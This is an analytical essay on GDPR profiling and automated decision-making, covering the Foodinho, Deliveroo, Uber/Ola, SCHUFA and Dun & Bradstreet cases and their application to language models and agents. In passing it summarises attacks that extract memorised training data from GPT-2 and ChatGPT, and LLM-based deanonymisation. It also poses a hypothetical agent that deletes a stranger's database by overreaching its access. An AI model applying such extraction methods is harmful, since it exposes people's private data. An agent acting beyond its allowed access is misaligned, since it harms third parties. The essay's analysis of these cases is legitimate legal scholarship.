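The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) was the authority's first decision about riders. Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) explains that Foodinho itself had to verify that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate. In Bologna, by contrast, the unions had to sue to show discrimination. A Milan court annulled the Garante's decision in April 2022, but the Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court, so the order became final.

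In the Deliveroo case, the Garante objected to both the scoring of riders and how closely the company watched them. The app recorded each rider's position every 12 seconds, and the company kept the routes for six months. According to a note on JD Supra, the authority also found that Deliveroo was not open enough about how it assigned orders and shifts.

The 2024 decision is the most useful on profiling because Foodinho denied doing any, and told riders so in its privacy notice. The Garante found that the score was profiling under Article 4(4) because its inputs measured riders' performance (orders delivered and high-demand work), reliability (no-shows) and behaviour (customer ratings). Foodinho had claimed there was no risk of discrimination because the inputs took no account of sex, age, health or similar characteristics. Deliveroo had made a similar argument in Bologna, and the Garante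 rejected Foodinho's for similar reasons. Customers may rate a rider lower because of how they perceive that rider, and measures based on delivery performance can penalise people for their age, sex or health.

Foodinho also argued that it needed no impact assessment because it did not profile riders. By the time of the inspections, it had assessed only facial recognition. It produced an assessment of the score and location tracking in February 2024, but the Garante found that this did not address the specific risks of automated processing. In that assessment, the company said it would stop rescaling riders' scores against one another.

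The accuracy failing concerned the message sent to Sebastian Galassi, the rider whose death in October 2022 prompted the inquiry. After an employee deactivated his account by hand, the system sent him a notice that he had broken the terms and conditions. Foodinho blamed human error, but the Garante blamed the configuration, because the software sent the same text at every change of status, whatever the reason. The text was therefore false for riders who had done nothing wrong, and it did not mention that they could ask for their accounts back.

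Foodinho justified facial recognition as a way to stop people from renting out their accounts, often in exploitative conditions. The Garante found no Italian law that allows companies to process workers' biometric data for this purpose. It added that a rider could pass the check and then hand the phone to someone else, and that Foodinho had managed without the system for more than seven months.

### What the app sent out

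Part of the 2024 case came from a report about the couriers' app that the Garante received in July 2023. QuotidianoPiù (2024) attributes the report to a group of computer experts. The experts belonged to Reversing.works, whose members describe their methods in a 2023 report for the European Trade Union Institute.

An app encrypts the data it sends, so someone watching the network cannot read it. Researchers who control the phone can read the data by installing their own security certificate and routing the traffic through a proxy, a computer that decrypts each message, records it and passes it on. They can also take apart the app's code to see which outside companies' software it contains. With a courier's account, they can then list which company receives which data, and when.

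Inspectors checked the app and its servers on 26 and 27 July 2023. The Garante records that Foodinho sent couriers' email addresses, phone numbers and ID numbers to Braze, a company that sends marketing and service messages. It also sent the ID numbers to mParticle, a customer-data company, and to Google's Firebase service, which received details of the phone as well. The app collected location data while running in the background and, until 22 August 2023, even when the rider had not opened it. Foodinho attributed the transfers to technical errors and said the recipients were only suppliers working on its behalf.

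Besides the excellence score, the inspectors found a score called "rating". Foodinho's staff could not explain it at first, but later said it was left over from an old version of the app, which since 2021 had assigned every Italian courier a fixed 4.5. A related database still calculated ratings from customer feedback for a business model that Glovo did not use in Italy. The company called the 4.5 meaningless, but the Garante treated it as inaccurate and unnecessary personal data, even though nobody had used it to decide anything.

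Traffic analysis is useful because it does not depend on what the company chooses to disclose. But it reveals only what leaves the phone, so the inspectors needed access to Foodinho's databases to find the ratings. This limit is more serious with a chatbot, because an outsider can record the question and the answer, but any profile of the user is on the provider's servers.

### Models trained on text that names people

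Suppose a newspaper's website names Marta as a witness to an accident, and a company trains a language model on millions of pages including that one. The company processed her data when it collected the page. It is less clear whether the finished model, a very large set of numbers, still contains her data.

Ireland's authority put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that regulators cannot treat all such models as anonymous and must judge case by case. Training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if they contain no record of Marta. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators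 must consider all the means that the company or someone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models fail this test by design, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

The EDPB cites *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues. They generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news reports and 32 contained contact details. In 2023 a team including Nasr and Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, which led it to output training text. They recovered over 10,000 passages for about $200.

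Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in July 2024. It argued that language models store no personal data, because they hold fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, and that an occasional leak does not prove otherwise. The EDPB's test is more convincing, because a phone number that someone can retrieve for a few dollars is available to them however the model encodes it. But Hamburg's argument does explain why most people named once on the web probably can't be found in a model.

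Under later guidance and case law, whether a model contains personal data depends more on who holds it. In July 2025 the CNIL recommended that developers test their models with extraction attacks and document the results. It also accepted that strong safeguards around a model might take use of the whole system outside the GDPR. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data can be personal for the body that has the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. By that reasoning, a model could contain personal data for its developer, which has the training set, but not for every company that uses it. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to write a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, and the EDPB objected.

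None of this settles whether the model profiles Marta. The EDPB expressly left profiling and automated decisions out of its analysis and referred readers to the existing guidelines. On the wording of Article 4(4), ordinary training is not profiling, because the software adjusts its parameters to predict text, not to evaluate the people mentioned in it. But when a recruiter types in Marta's name and asks whether she is reliable, the system uses whatever information it has about her to evaluate a personal aspect, which fits the definition.

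A model's answer about a person may be invented. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he had murdered two of his children, mixed with correct details about his family and home town. The Garante's treatment of the 4.5 rating suggests that a false statement about an identifiable person breaches the accuracy principle even if nobody acts on it. Such a statement is harder to correct in a model, which has no single entry to change, than in Foodinho's database, where the company could delete a field.

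### Inferring traits from writing

A model can also profile people who never appeared in its training data. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, income and place of residence. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. One user mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model named the city. Removing names and places with standard anonymisation software was not an effective defence. The correct answers came from human annotators who read the same profiles, so the 85% partly measures agreement with careful readers. The researchers estimated that the model did the work about 100 times more cheaply than the annotators.

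Lermen, Paleka and colleagues went further in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and tried to identify the writers. In their tests, language models matched pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people, for instance Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn pages. At best, the models found 68% of the true matches, and nine out of ten matches they proposed were right. The best older method found almost none. This also affects the EDPB's test, which depends on the means that people are reasonably likely to use. As identification gets cheaper, more supposedly anonymous text becomes personal data.

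Personality is harder to infer than the city someone lives in. Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate personality traits from Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at 0.29 on average. Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested fairly small models from 2025 on 555 interviews and found no correlation above 0.27, so current models may do better.

A correlation of 0.29 is a poor basis for decisions about individuals. Suppose the Zaragoza logistics company asks a model which of its drivers are more conscientious than the median driver. If both the model's estimates and the questionnaire scores follow a bell curve, the chance that they put a driver on the same side of the median is ½ + arcsin(0.29)/π, or about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The company would be profiling, because the definition in Article 4(4) covers predictions of reliability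 and behaviour. It would also struggle to meet the standard of accuracy that the Garante demanded of Foodinho.

The law is less clear on inferences that nobody requests. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) showed that an open model's estimates of a user's age, sex, education and social class could be read from its internal state during a chat, and that altering those estimates changed its answers. One could call this profiling, because the system processes a person's words and treats them differently according to an inferred trait. But any language model responds to style, and a rule that covered every such response would make every chatbot conversation profiling. The regulators' emphasis on purpose offers a workable limit. Under that limit, a provider profiles its users if it builds the system to tailor answers to inferred traits.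 If the effect is unintended, the GDPR's duties of fairness and accuracy are a better fit.

### Assistants that remember

Many chatbots now keep information about their users between conversations. If Marta tells an assistant that she is vegetarian and it saves that, the provider holds personal data about her. If it saves that she gets anxious before deadlines, it has evaluated her. The GDPR's exemption for household activities covers Marta's own private use, but not the company that supplies the service.

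OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in April 2025 so that it could draw on all of a user's past conversations. The following month, the programmer Simon Willison used a short prompt to make the system print what it had compiled about him. Besides topics he had discussed, the text described how he liked to receive answers and gave a confidence level for each of these conclusions. This is close to a textbook profile, even though a user may want it. Willison objected mainly that he had not known what the system was using. He learned about the profile by looking for it, as the inspectors did with the rating of 4.5.

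Foodinho's excellence score covered the last 28 days, but an assistant with such a memory may go on using a remark from three years ago. The Garante objected to Foodinho's blanket retention period of ten years because the company had not matched it to the purpose of each kind of data. By the same reasoning, a provider that keeps a user's dietary preferences, moods and working habits for as long as the account exists would have to justify that period separately for each.

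The risk is greater when the assistant stores information about people other than its user. A dispatcher's assistant might note that a worker named Marta answers slowly, complains about night shifts and missed Saturday because of a strike. The dispatcher is working, so the household exemption does not apply, and the notes evaluate Marta's performance much as Glovo's score did. Deliveroo's ranking was unfair because it ignored the reason for an absence. Here the notes include the reason, and the assistant could use it to excuse Marta or to offer her fewer shifts. Her employer would need a lawful basis for recording union activity and a way to check how the assistant used that record.

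## What counts as an automated decision

When an assistant records that Marta missed Saturday because of a strike, it profiles her, but nothing has happened to her yet. Article 22 of the GDPR applies at a later point, when software makes a decision about a person. The EU's highest court first interpreted the article in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) breaks it into three conditions, and a case has to satisfy them all:

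- there is a decision about the person;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which can include profiling;
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them "similarly significantly".

Whether a decision is *solely* automated depends on how much human reviewers actually do. The article's conditions on decision and effect determine which parts of a company's software it can cover.

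If the software meets all three conditions, the company may use it only where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The company must also explain the logic involved, which is why the drivers in Amsterdam cared so much about the classification.

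Legal limits on automated decisions are older than the GDPR. A French law of 1978 barred judges from basing rulings on automated personality profiles, and public authorities and private parties from basing decisions solely on them. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to all member states, but courts rarely applied it. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, admit that they, like many scholars, had expected the GDPR's version to remain unused in practice.

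One reason for the neglect is vagueness. The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble states that a decision may include a "measure", and gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A legal effect is fairly easy to recognise because it changes somebody's rights, as when a contract is cancelled or a benefit refused. Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, whether an effect is "similarly significant" depends on whether the decision can seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact lasts, and whether it can lead to exclusion or discrimination.

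The effect of a decision by Marta's app depends on the facts. Permanent deactivation ends her contract, so it has a legal effect. A suspension for carrying too much cash has a trivial effect if she can deposit the money in ten minutes. But if every deposit point is closed until Monday, the same suspension makes her lose the busiest shifts of the week.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on three claims by drivers. In the first, Uber drivers wanted to know how the app matched them with passengers. The court accepted that software did the matching, but held that the drivers had not adequately explained why this had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The court also found that Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities and assignment of trips had some effect on drivers' behaviour, but that the Ola drivers had not proved the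 effect was significant.

By contrast, if Ola's computers classed a ride as invalid, they automatically deducted money from the driver as a penalty. Gellert and colleagues explain that the court found this significant because it affected the driver's rights under the agreement with Ola.

The distinction looks odd in money terms. A hypothetical driver does 12 rides a day at €14 each, 230 days a year. If a change in the matching software sends one in ten of his rides to other drivers, he loses 1.2 × 14 × 230 = €3,864 a year. On the 2021 reasoning, a €10 penalty is a significant decision, but this change probably isn't.

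The court's approach makes more sense in terms of rights. A deduction from the fare for a finished ride takes money the driver is already owed, whereas no driver has a contractual claim to the next passenger. The ruling is harder to defend on the question of proof. The drivers had to show how strongly the matching system affected them before they could learn how it worked, but they were asking because they couldn't tell how it affected them.

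The third claim came from drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Nobody doubted that losing all work on the platform affected them significantly. They lost because they did not dispute Uber's statement that a team of employees made the decisions, and Dutch civil procedure treats undisputed facts as proven.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a much wider view. According to Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, the court's list of automated decisions covers assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating accounts in response to suspected fraud. Article 22 had not changed in the two years between the rulings. The main difference was that the Court of Appeal measured a decision's effect by the driver's access to work and income rather than by his contractual rights.

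Ride assignment directly affects drivers, since a driver who gets fewer rides earns less. Pricing also counted because it determines what the driver is paid. This was a bolder inclusion, since the price of a trip depends largely on the route and demand, and is arguably not a decision about the driver at all.

Ratings and fraud scores affect drivers through what the company does with them. A rating is a simple average of passengers' stars, but a driver with a low one could lose access to Uber's app. A fraud score is only a prediction until it changes how the company treats the driver. By counting such scores as automated decisions, the appeal court in effect treated the score itself, rather than the company's later act, as the decision. Eight months later, the EU's highest court did the same for credit scores.

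The dispute over deactivation was again about the role of Uber's staff. This time the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

On the wider reading, every ride offer is a decision. Uber makes an enormous number of these each day, and each one could in principle entitle a driver to human intervention. No employee could usefully review why a driver missed one particular ride. A driver can sensibly contest a pattern, such as a month in which his rides fell by a third after the company changed a setting. Article 22 refers to "a decision", in the singular, but the platform cases apply it to many decisions.

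### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the result to banks and other businesses. A woman identified in the judgment as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96%, and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

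The Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's application "in almost all cases", so the score played a determining role. The Court reasoned that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a calculation.

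The Court's main argument was that a narrower reading would allow companies to circumvent Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision and the score was mere preparation, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, even though its software had settled the outcome. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. She would lose a protection she would have had if one company had both scored her and refused her.

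The Court also read the article's "right not to be subject" to a decision as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. This settled an old dispute over whether a company could automate such decisions until somebody objected. If software alone had closed the accounts that Foodinho deactivated, the Garante could have intervened without a complaint from any courier.

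Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), welcomes the ruling but objects that the same score can now be a decision when one bank relies on it and not when another treats it as one factor among several. SCHUFA must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would have to know in advance how each buyer will use the score. The problem grows when landlords, employers and insurers buy scores too. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to American law, which makes credit agencies disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the buyer uses the scores.

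The objection is fair, but SCHUFA has contracts with its customers and can ask them how much weight they give the score. An applicant has no such means, and a bank that wants to avoid trouble has good reason to answer that the score is only one factor.

The reasoning on circumvention also leaves a gap, because it depends on three parties being involved. Foodinho both calculates Marta's excellence score and uses it to open the booking calendar, so it has no other company to shift responsibility to. A court could treat her score as a decision, as the Amsterdam judges did with ratings, or say that the decision comes when the calendar shows her no Saturday slots. The choice makes little difference to Marta, since Foodinho would owe her the same explanation either way.

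### A language model that ranks applicants

A recruiter receives 200 applications for one job. She gives them to a general-purpose language model with the job advertisement, asks it to score each one from 0 to 100, and reads the 20 with the highest scores.

The existing concept of an automated decision fits well for the 180 people whose applications the recruiter never opened. The model's score determined their outcome, and losing a chance of employment is a standard example of a significant effect. Her careful reading of the other 20 applications doesn't change this, because it made no difference to the 180. Someone she interviewed and then turned down is in a different position, since a person made that decision. The same ranking can therefore be an automated decision for most of the applicants and not for the rest.

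She would then need one of the exceptions. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have to use software to draw up a shortlist, but with 200 she would struggle to show that this is necessary. Article 22 also forbids automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership, unless the person has explicitly consented or legislation allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Deliveroo's ranking could leave such data out because it used only two indices. A language model reads the whole CV, which may mention a year off for chemotherapy or a term as a union delegate, and the recruiter cannot easily show that neither affected the score.

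The SCHUFA reasoning is harder to apply when one asks whose decision it was. A company that sells software for scoring CVs is much like SCHUFA, because it designs the score, knows its purpose and keeps the method secret. The provider of a general-purpose model resembles SCHUFA less, because the recruiter's prompt created the score and the provider's next customer may use the model for something unrelated. Genicot's objection is far more serious here, because whether the provider counts as a decision-maker would depend on events it never sees. It seems more sensible to treat the recruiter as the decision-maker, since the recruiter holds the prompt, the applications and the scores.

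That answer only partly closes the gap. The recruiter can show a rejected applicant everything that went into the model and still not know why he scored 71 and the next person 78. She knows more about the score than the bank knew about SCHUFA's formula, but the Court's concern that nobody can answer the applicant remains.

A recruiter may also use a chatbot without asking for a score. For example, the recruiter might ask whether there is "anything to worry about" in each file and reject the candidates who prompt a long reply. The Court's reasoning doesn't depend on a number, so a written assessment could also count as an automated decision. This would be harder to prove, because there would be no cut-off to show that the recruiter drew strongly on the answer.

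### A refusal in forty steps

The recruiter's model gives one answer per applicant, but an agent takes a series of actions, and it may be hard to identify a decision among them. For example, a home insurer might use an agent to handle water damage claims. The agent reads the claim, checks the policy, examines the photographs, looks up earlier claims, compares the plumber's invoice with local prices, and so on. After forty steps, it sends a refusal.

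The refusal itself is easy to classify because it denies the customer money that the policy may entitle her to, much as Ola's penalties took money that drivers had earned. If no person was meaningfully involved, Article 22 applies, however many steps the agent took.

It is harder to say whether the individual steps also count as decisions. At step nine, the agent might have classified the leak as gradual from one photograph, when the policy covers only sudden leaks. The later steps would then simply follow from that classification. If another company's agent had supplied it, SCHUFA would apply almost directly, because the insurer would have drawn strongly on an outside assessment of the customer's claim. When one insurer runs the whole chain, there is less need to treat each step as a separate decision, because the customer can challenge the mistake at step nine by challenging the refusal.

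Measuring the effect at the end of the chain can reveal a large error that looks small at each step. Suppose each of the forty steps is a check that wrongly flags 0.5% of valid claims, independently of the others, and one flag is enough for a refusal. The insurer then refuses 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%, of valid claims. An auditor who examined the steps one by one would find an error rate of one in 200 at each and might well be satisfied. The drivers had the same problem with ride matching, where individually trivial losses added up to a significant one.

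An automated decision is harder to identify when the agent never refuses a claim. It might ask for the original invoice, then a second report from the plumber, then new photographs in better light, until the customer gives up. She never receives a denial, so there is no date on which anybody decided her claim. The Amsterdam appeal ruling is useful here because the court treated the assignment of rides as automated decisions about a driver, even though a driver who doesn't get a ride receives no refusal either. The preamble's word "measure" and the regulators' reference to people's behaviour and choices also suggest that a decision doesn't require an explicit refusal. But the customer would need evidence of a pattern, such as figures showing that the agent sends more requests to people with large claims, and only the insurer has those figures. Rules on how quickly and fairly insurers must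 handle claims would probably help her sooner.

### Damage without a decision about anyone

An agent can also do serious harm to someone it has never assessed. Suppose a software company tells its agent to free up storage space. Because of a configuration error, the agent can reach a baker's server. It deletes her order database, and she loses a week's income.

The effect on the baker is certainly significant, and in everyday speech the agent "decided" to delete the files. But Article 22 also requires that the decision concern a person and rest on the processing of her data, and the agent had processed file sizes and dates. Uber's pricing is about as far as the concept has been extended, and there the company knew the driver, had a contract with him and set his pay, whereas the baker was a stranger. Even if her database held customers' names and addresses, which would bring in the GDPR's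 rules on security and data breaches, the agent did not evaluate any of those customers.

A wider definition of "decision" would not help the baker much. The safeguards in Article 22 let a person put her case to a human and contest the result, but the baker has no result to contest. She needs a backup and compensation, and she needed someone to notice earlier that the agent could reach her server. Those are matters for liability law, computer crime law and technical limits on what agents can do. If "decision" covered every harmful action by software, it would also cover a faulty irrigation system, and Article 22 would no longer be tied to judgments about people, where human review is useful.

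The baker's case could still involve an automated decision if her hosting company's own security agent misclassified her attempts to recover the files as an attack and closed her account. That decision would concern an identifiable customer and closely resemble Uber's deactivations.

### Rewriting the rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. The European Commission proposed changes to the EU's Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package of amendments to digital legislation.

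| | GDPR today | United Kingdom since February 2026 | Commission proposal of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, except where the decision uses sensitive data | Allowed in the same three cases |
| A human could have taken the decision | Can count against a company that claims automation was necessary | Makes no difference for most data | Does not by itself make automation unnecessary |
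| Who defines a significant effect | Courts, with regulators' guidelines | Courts, but ministers can specify by regulation | Courts, with regulators' guidelines |

The British reform keeps the conditions on decision and effect, so an Uber driver in London still has to show both. But a company can now close accounts automatically without relying on contract, legislation or consent, provided it has another lawful basis for using the data, tells the driver about the decision, and lets him respond, ask for human intervention and contest it. The stricter rules still apply to decisions based entirely or partly on sensitive data, which could matter for language models in particular because people put so much sensitive information in letters and CVs. Ministers can also declare by regulation whether a type of decision has a significant effect, so a British minister could settle the question about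 ride matching that was argued at length in Amsterdam.

The European digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the Commission's text turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. That change alone matters less than it sounds, because a rule that forbids something except in three cases permits the same things as a rule that allows it only in those cases. However, courts tend to read exceptions narrowly and might read a list of permissions more generously.

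The change to necessity is more substantial. The Commission wants to establish that a company can call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied this change to four past workplace cases, including the Uber deactivations. They conclude that Uber would have been in a stronger position because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary to perform its contracts with drivers.

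That seems right but incomplete, and the institute is part of the trade union movement, which has a stake in the outcome. In the real case, Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Under the new text, it could have conceded that software had made them and relied on necessity. But it would still have had to let the drivers put their case to a person, and the court found that it had not heard them. The change would more clearly affect the recruiter with 200 applications, who could no longer lose the argument about necessity simply because a colleague had time to read them all.

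The member states have been less supportive than the Commission of parts of the plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the governments' first compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The rule on necessity was still in the draft of 21 May, or had been restored by then. That draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble would still let a company automate a decision that a human could take. It adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one, which requires comparing automated methods with each other but not with a human decision-maker.

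EU governments expected to settle a common position in June, but the industry association AAVIT reports in *Digital Omnibus* that the item came off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The governments agreed on 21 October. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament has its own position.

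Parliament looks less willing to loosen the rule. In June, a joint draft from two of its committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed many changes, including over 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy that the campaign group noyb analysed for its *Ranking* of who supports what. In March, the EU's heads of government urged the institutions to agree on all such packages before the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). In mid-November the file was still before Parliament.

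## The right to an explanation

A driver who wants to contest an automated decision first has to find out why the software reached it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, as well as their significance and likely consequences. But the GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, a paragraph of its preamble. Recitals help judges interpret EU legislation but are not binding on their own.

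### The dispute over the text

In 2017 three Oxford researchers, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš's commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, summarises their position. The three read Article 15(1)(h) as a duty to describe, before any decision, how the system works in general. On that reading, Foodinho would have to tell Marta that her score depends on deliveries, customer ratings, high-demand hours and no-shows, but not why it fell last week. The legislative history supported them, because an earlier draft of the GDPR included a right to an explanation and the binding articles of the final text did not.

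That same year, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the question was badly framed, because the GDPR's rights together require an explanation in practice (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Other scholars, and Europe's data protection regulators, pointed to Article 22(3), which lets people contest an automated decision. People cannot properly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the Amsterdam appeals, reports that Uber accused six drivers of "fraud or activities that may otherwise harm Uber, its users, and others". A driver can do little more than deny an accusation that broad.

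Wachter and her colleagues had the stronger argument about the GDPR's wording, but their reading left the right to contest with very little use, and people were soon trying to use that right in court. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of its automatic penalties for invalid rides, which Gellert and colleagues described as the first time a court recognised a GDPR right to an explanation. As late as August 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* described scholars as divided between a very limited "right to be informed" and a full right to an explanation.

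### Factors and their weights

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber and Ola, when explaining a decision, had to name the factors their systems took into account and give the "weighting" of each at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision, which requires much more than a general description of the software.

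Both companies argued that this would expose their trade secrets. Dutch law lets a company refuse an access request if refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court found that withholding everything was neither, since the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect what was commercially sensitive.

The court ruled against the drivers on one important point, holding that Article 15(1)(h) covers only the solely automated decisions that fall under Article 22. It accepted that the Dutch version could be read more widely, but relied on the English and French versions. The English version mentions Article 22 when describing the automated decisions that people can ask about, and requires an account of the logic "at least in those cases".

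Metikoš objects that "at least in those cases" can refer back to automated decision-making in general, in English and French as well as in Dutch. Austria's data protection authority had read the article that way in 2020, when it granted a request even though the decision was not fully automated. His practical objection is stronger than the grammatical one. Even when a person makes the final decision, software may do most of the work behind it, and the affected person needs an explanation just as much.

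The SCHUFA judgment, eight months later, removed part of the problem. If a manager at the Zaragoza logistics company signs whatever grade the model proposes, the grade itself probably counts as an automated decision, and the driver can ask for the logic behind it. If the manager instead weighs the grade against other things, she can explain her own reasoning, but under the Amsterdam reading the driver has no right to learn how the model arrived at the D.

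### €584,000 for saying too little

On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling that gave two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, a right to information. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union, reports that Uber had sent them only more details about the staff who reviewed their accounts, and nothing about the automated part of the decision. According to the statement, Uber also tried to argue again that the decision had not been automated at all.

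The penalty was €4,000 a day, so €584,000 covers 146 days. The judge refused to cap or suspend it, and suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

In the same judgment, the court found Uber's explanation to another driver sufficient for the time being, which shows the kind of explanation Uber could have given. *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (TechCrunch, 2023) reports that Uber told him an automated rule had used the number of cancelled rides for which he had received a cancellation fee, the number of rides he had completed, and the ratio between the two over a certain period. He had collected a disproportionate number of fees in a short time, which the rule treated as a sign of fraud.

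The driver wanted to know what ratio counted as fraud. Uber answered that disclosing it would make "fraud with impunity to just below that ratio childishly easy", and the judge agreed. Keeping the ratio secret seems reasonable for a rule against cheating, but it limits what the driver can contest. He can argue that Uber miscounted his cancellations or that passengers were to blame for them, but not that the limit is too strict, because he doesn't know what it is.

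The foundation WIE International has since used drivers' data in a collective claim against Uber. In its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation alleges that drivers still don't know which data Uber uses to set their pay and offer them rides, or what it infers from those data. The foundation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to analyse ride records that drivers had obtained through access requests. Oxera provisionally estimates that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The court has yet to test the claimant's figures, but they suggest that raw records from many drivers can reveal an effect that no individual explanation would show.

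### Ten euros a month

The EU's Court of Justice considered the right to an explanation in a case about a mobile phone contract. An operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman (CK in the judgment) because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. She asked how the assessment worked. The agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good.

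An Austrian court ruled that this was insufficient, and CK tried to have the ruling enforced, but it was unclear exactly what the agency had to hand over. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should give her the data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted it to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check its account.

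In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 15(1)(h) without adopting the expert's list. It compared the language versions, in which "meaningful" is translated as "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish, and concluded that the information should be all of these. It also reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it, so the article's purpose is to give them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in their case. Critics of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had made the same argument. The ruling settled the matter for courts, though scholars may still disagree about the drafting.

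The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The company has to give an explanation even if the system is complex. For a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The agency's account of "equal weighting" didn't match the result it had sent to the phone company, so it had to explain the difference.

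The Court went further than the Amsterdam judges on trade secrets. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, which the Court held was incompatible with the GDPR. Uber could still argue that publishing its cancellation ratio would help cheats, but it would have to show the ratio to the judge if the driver contested this.

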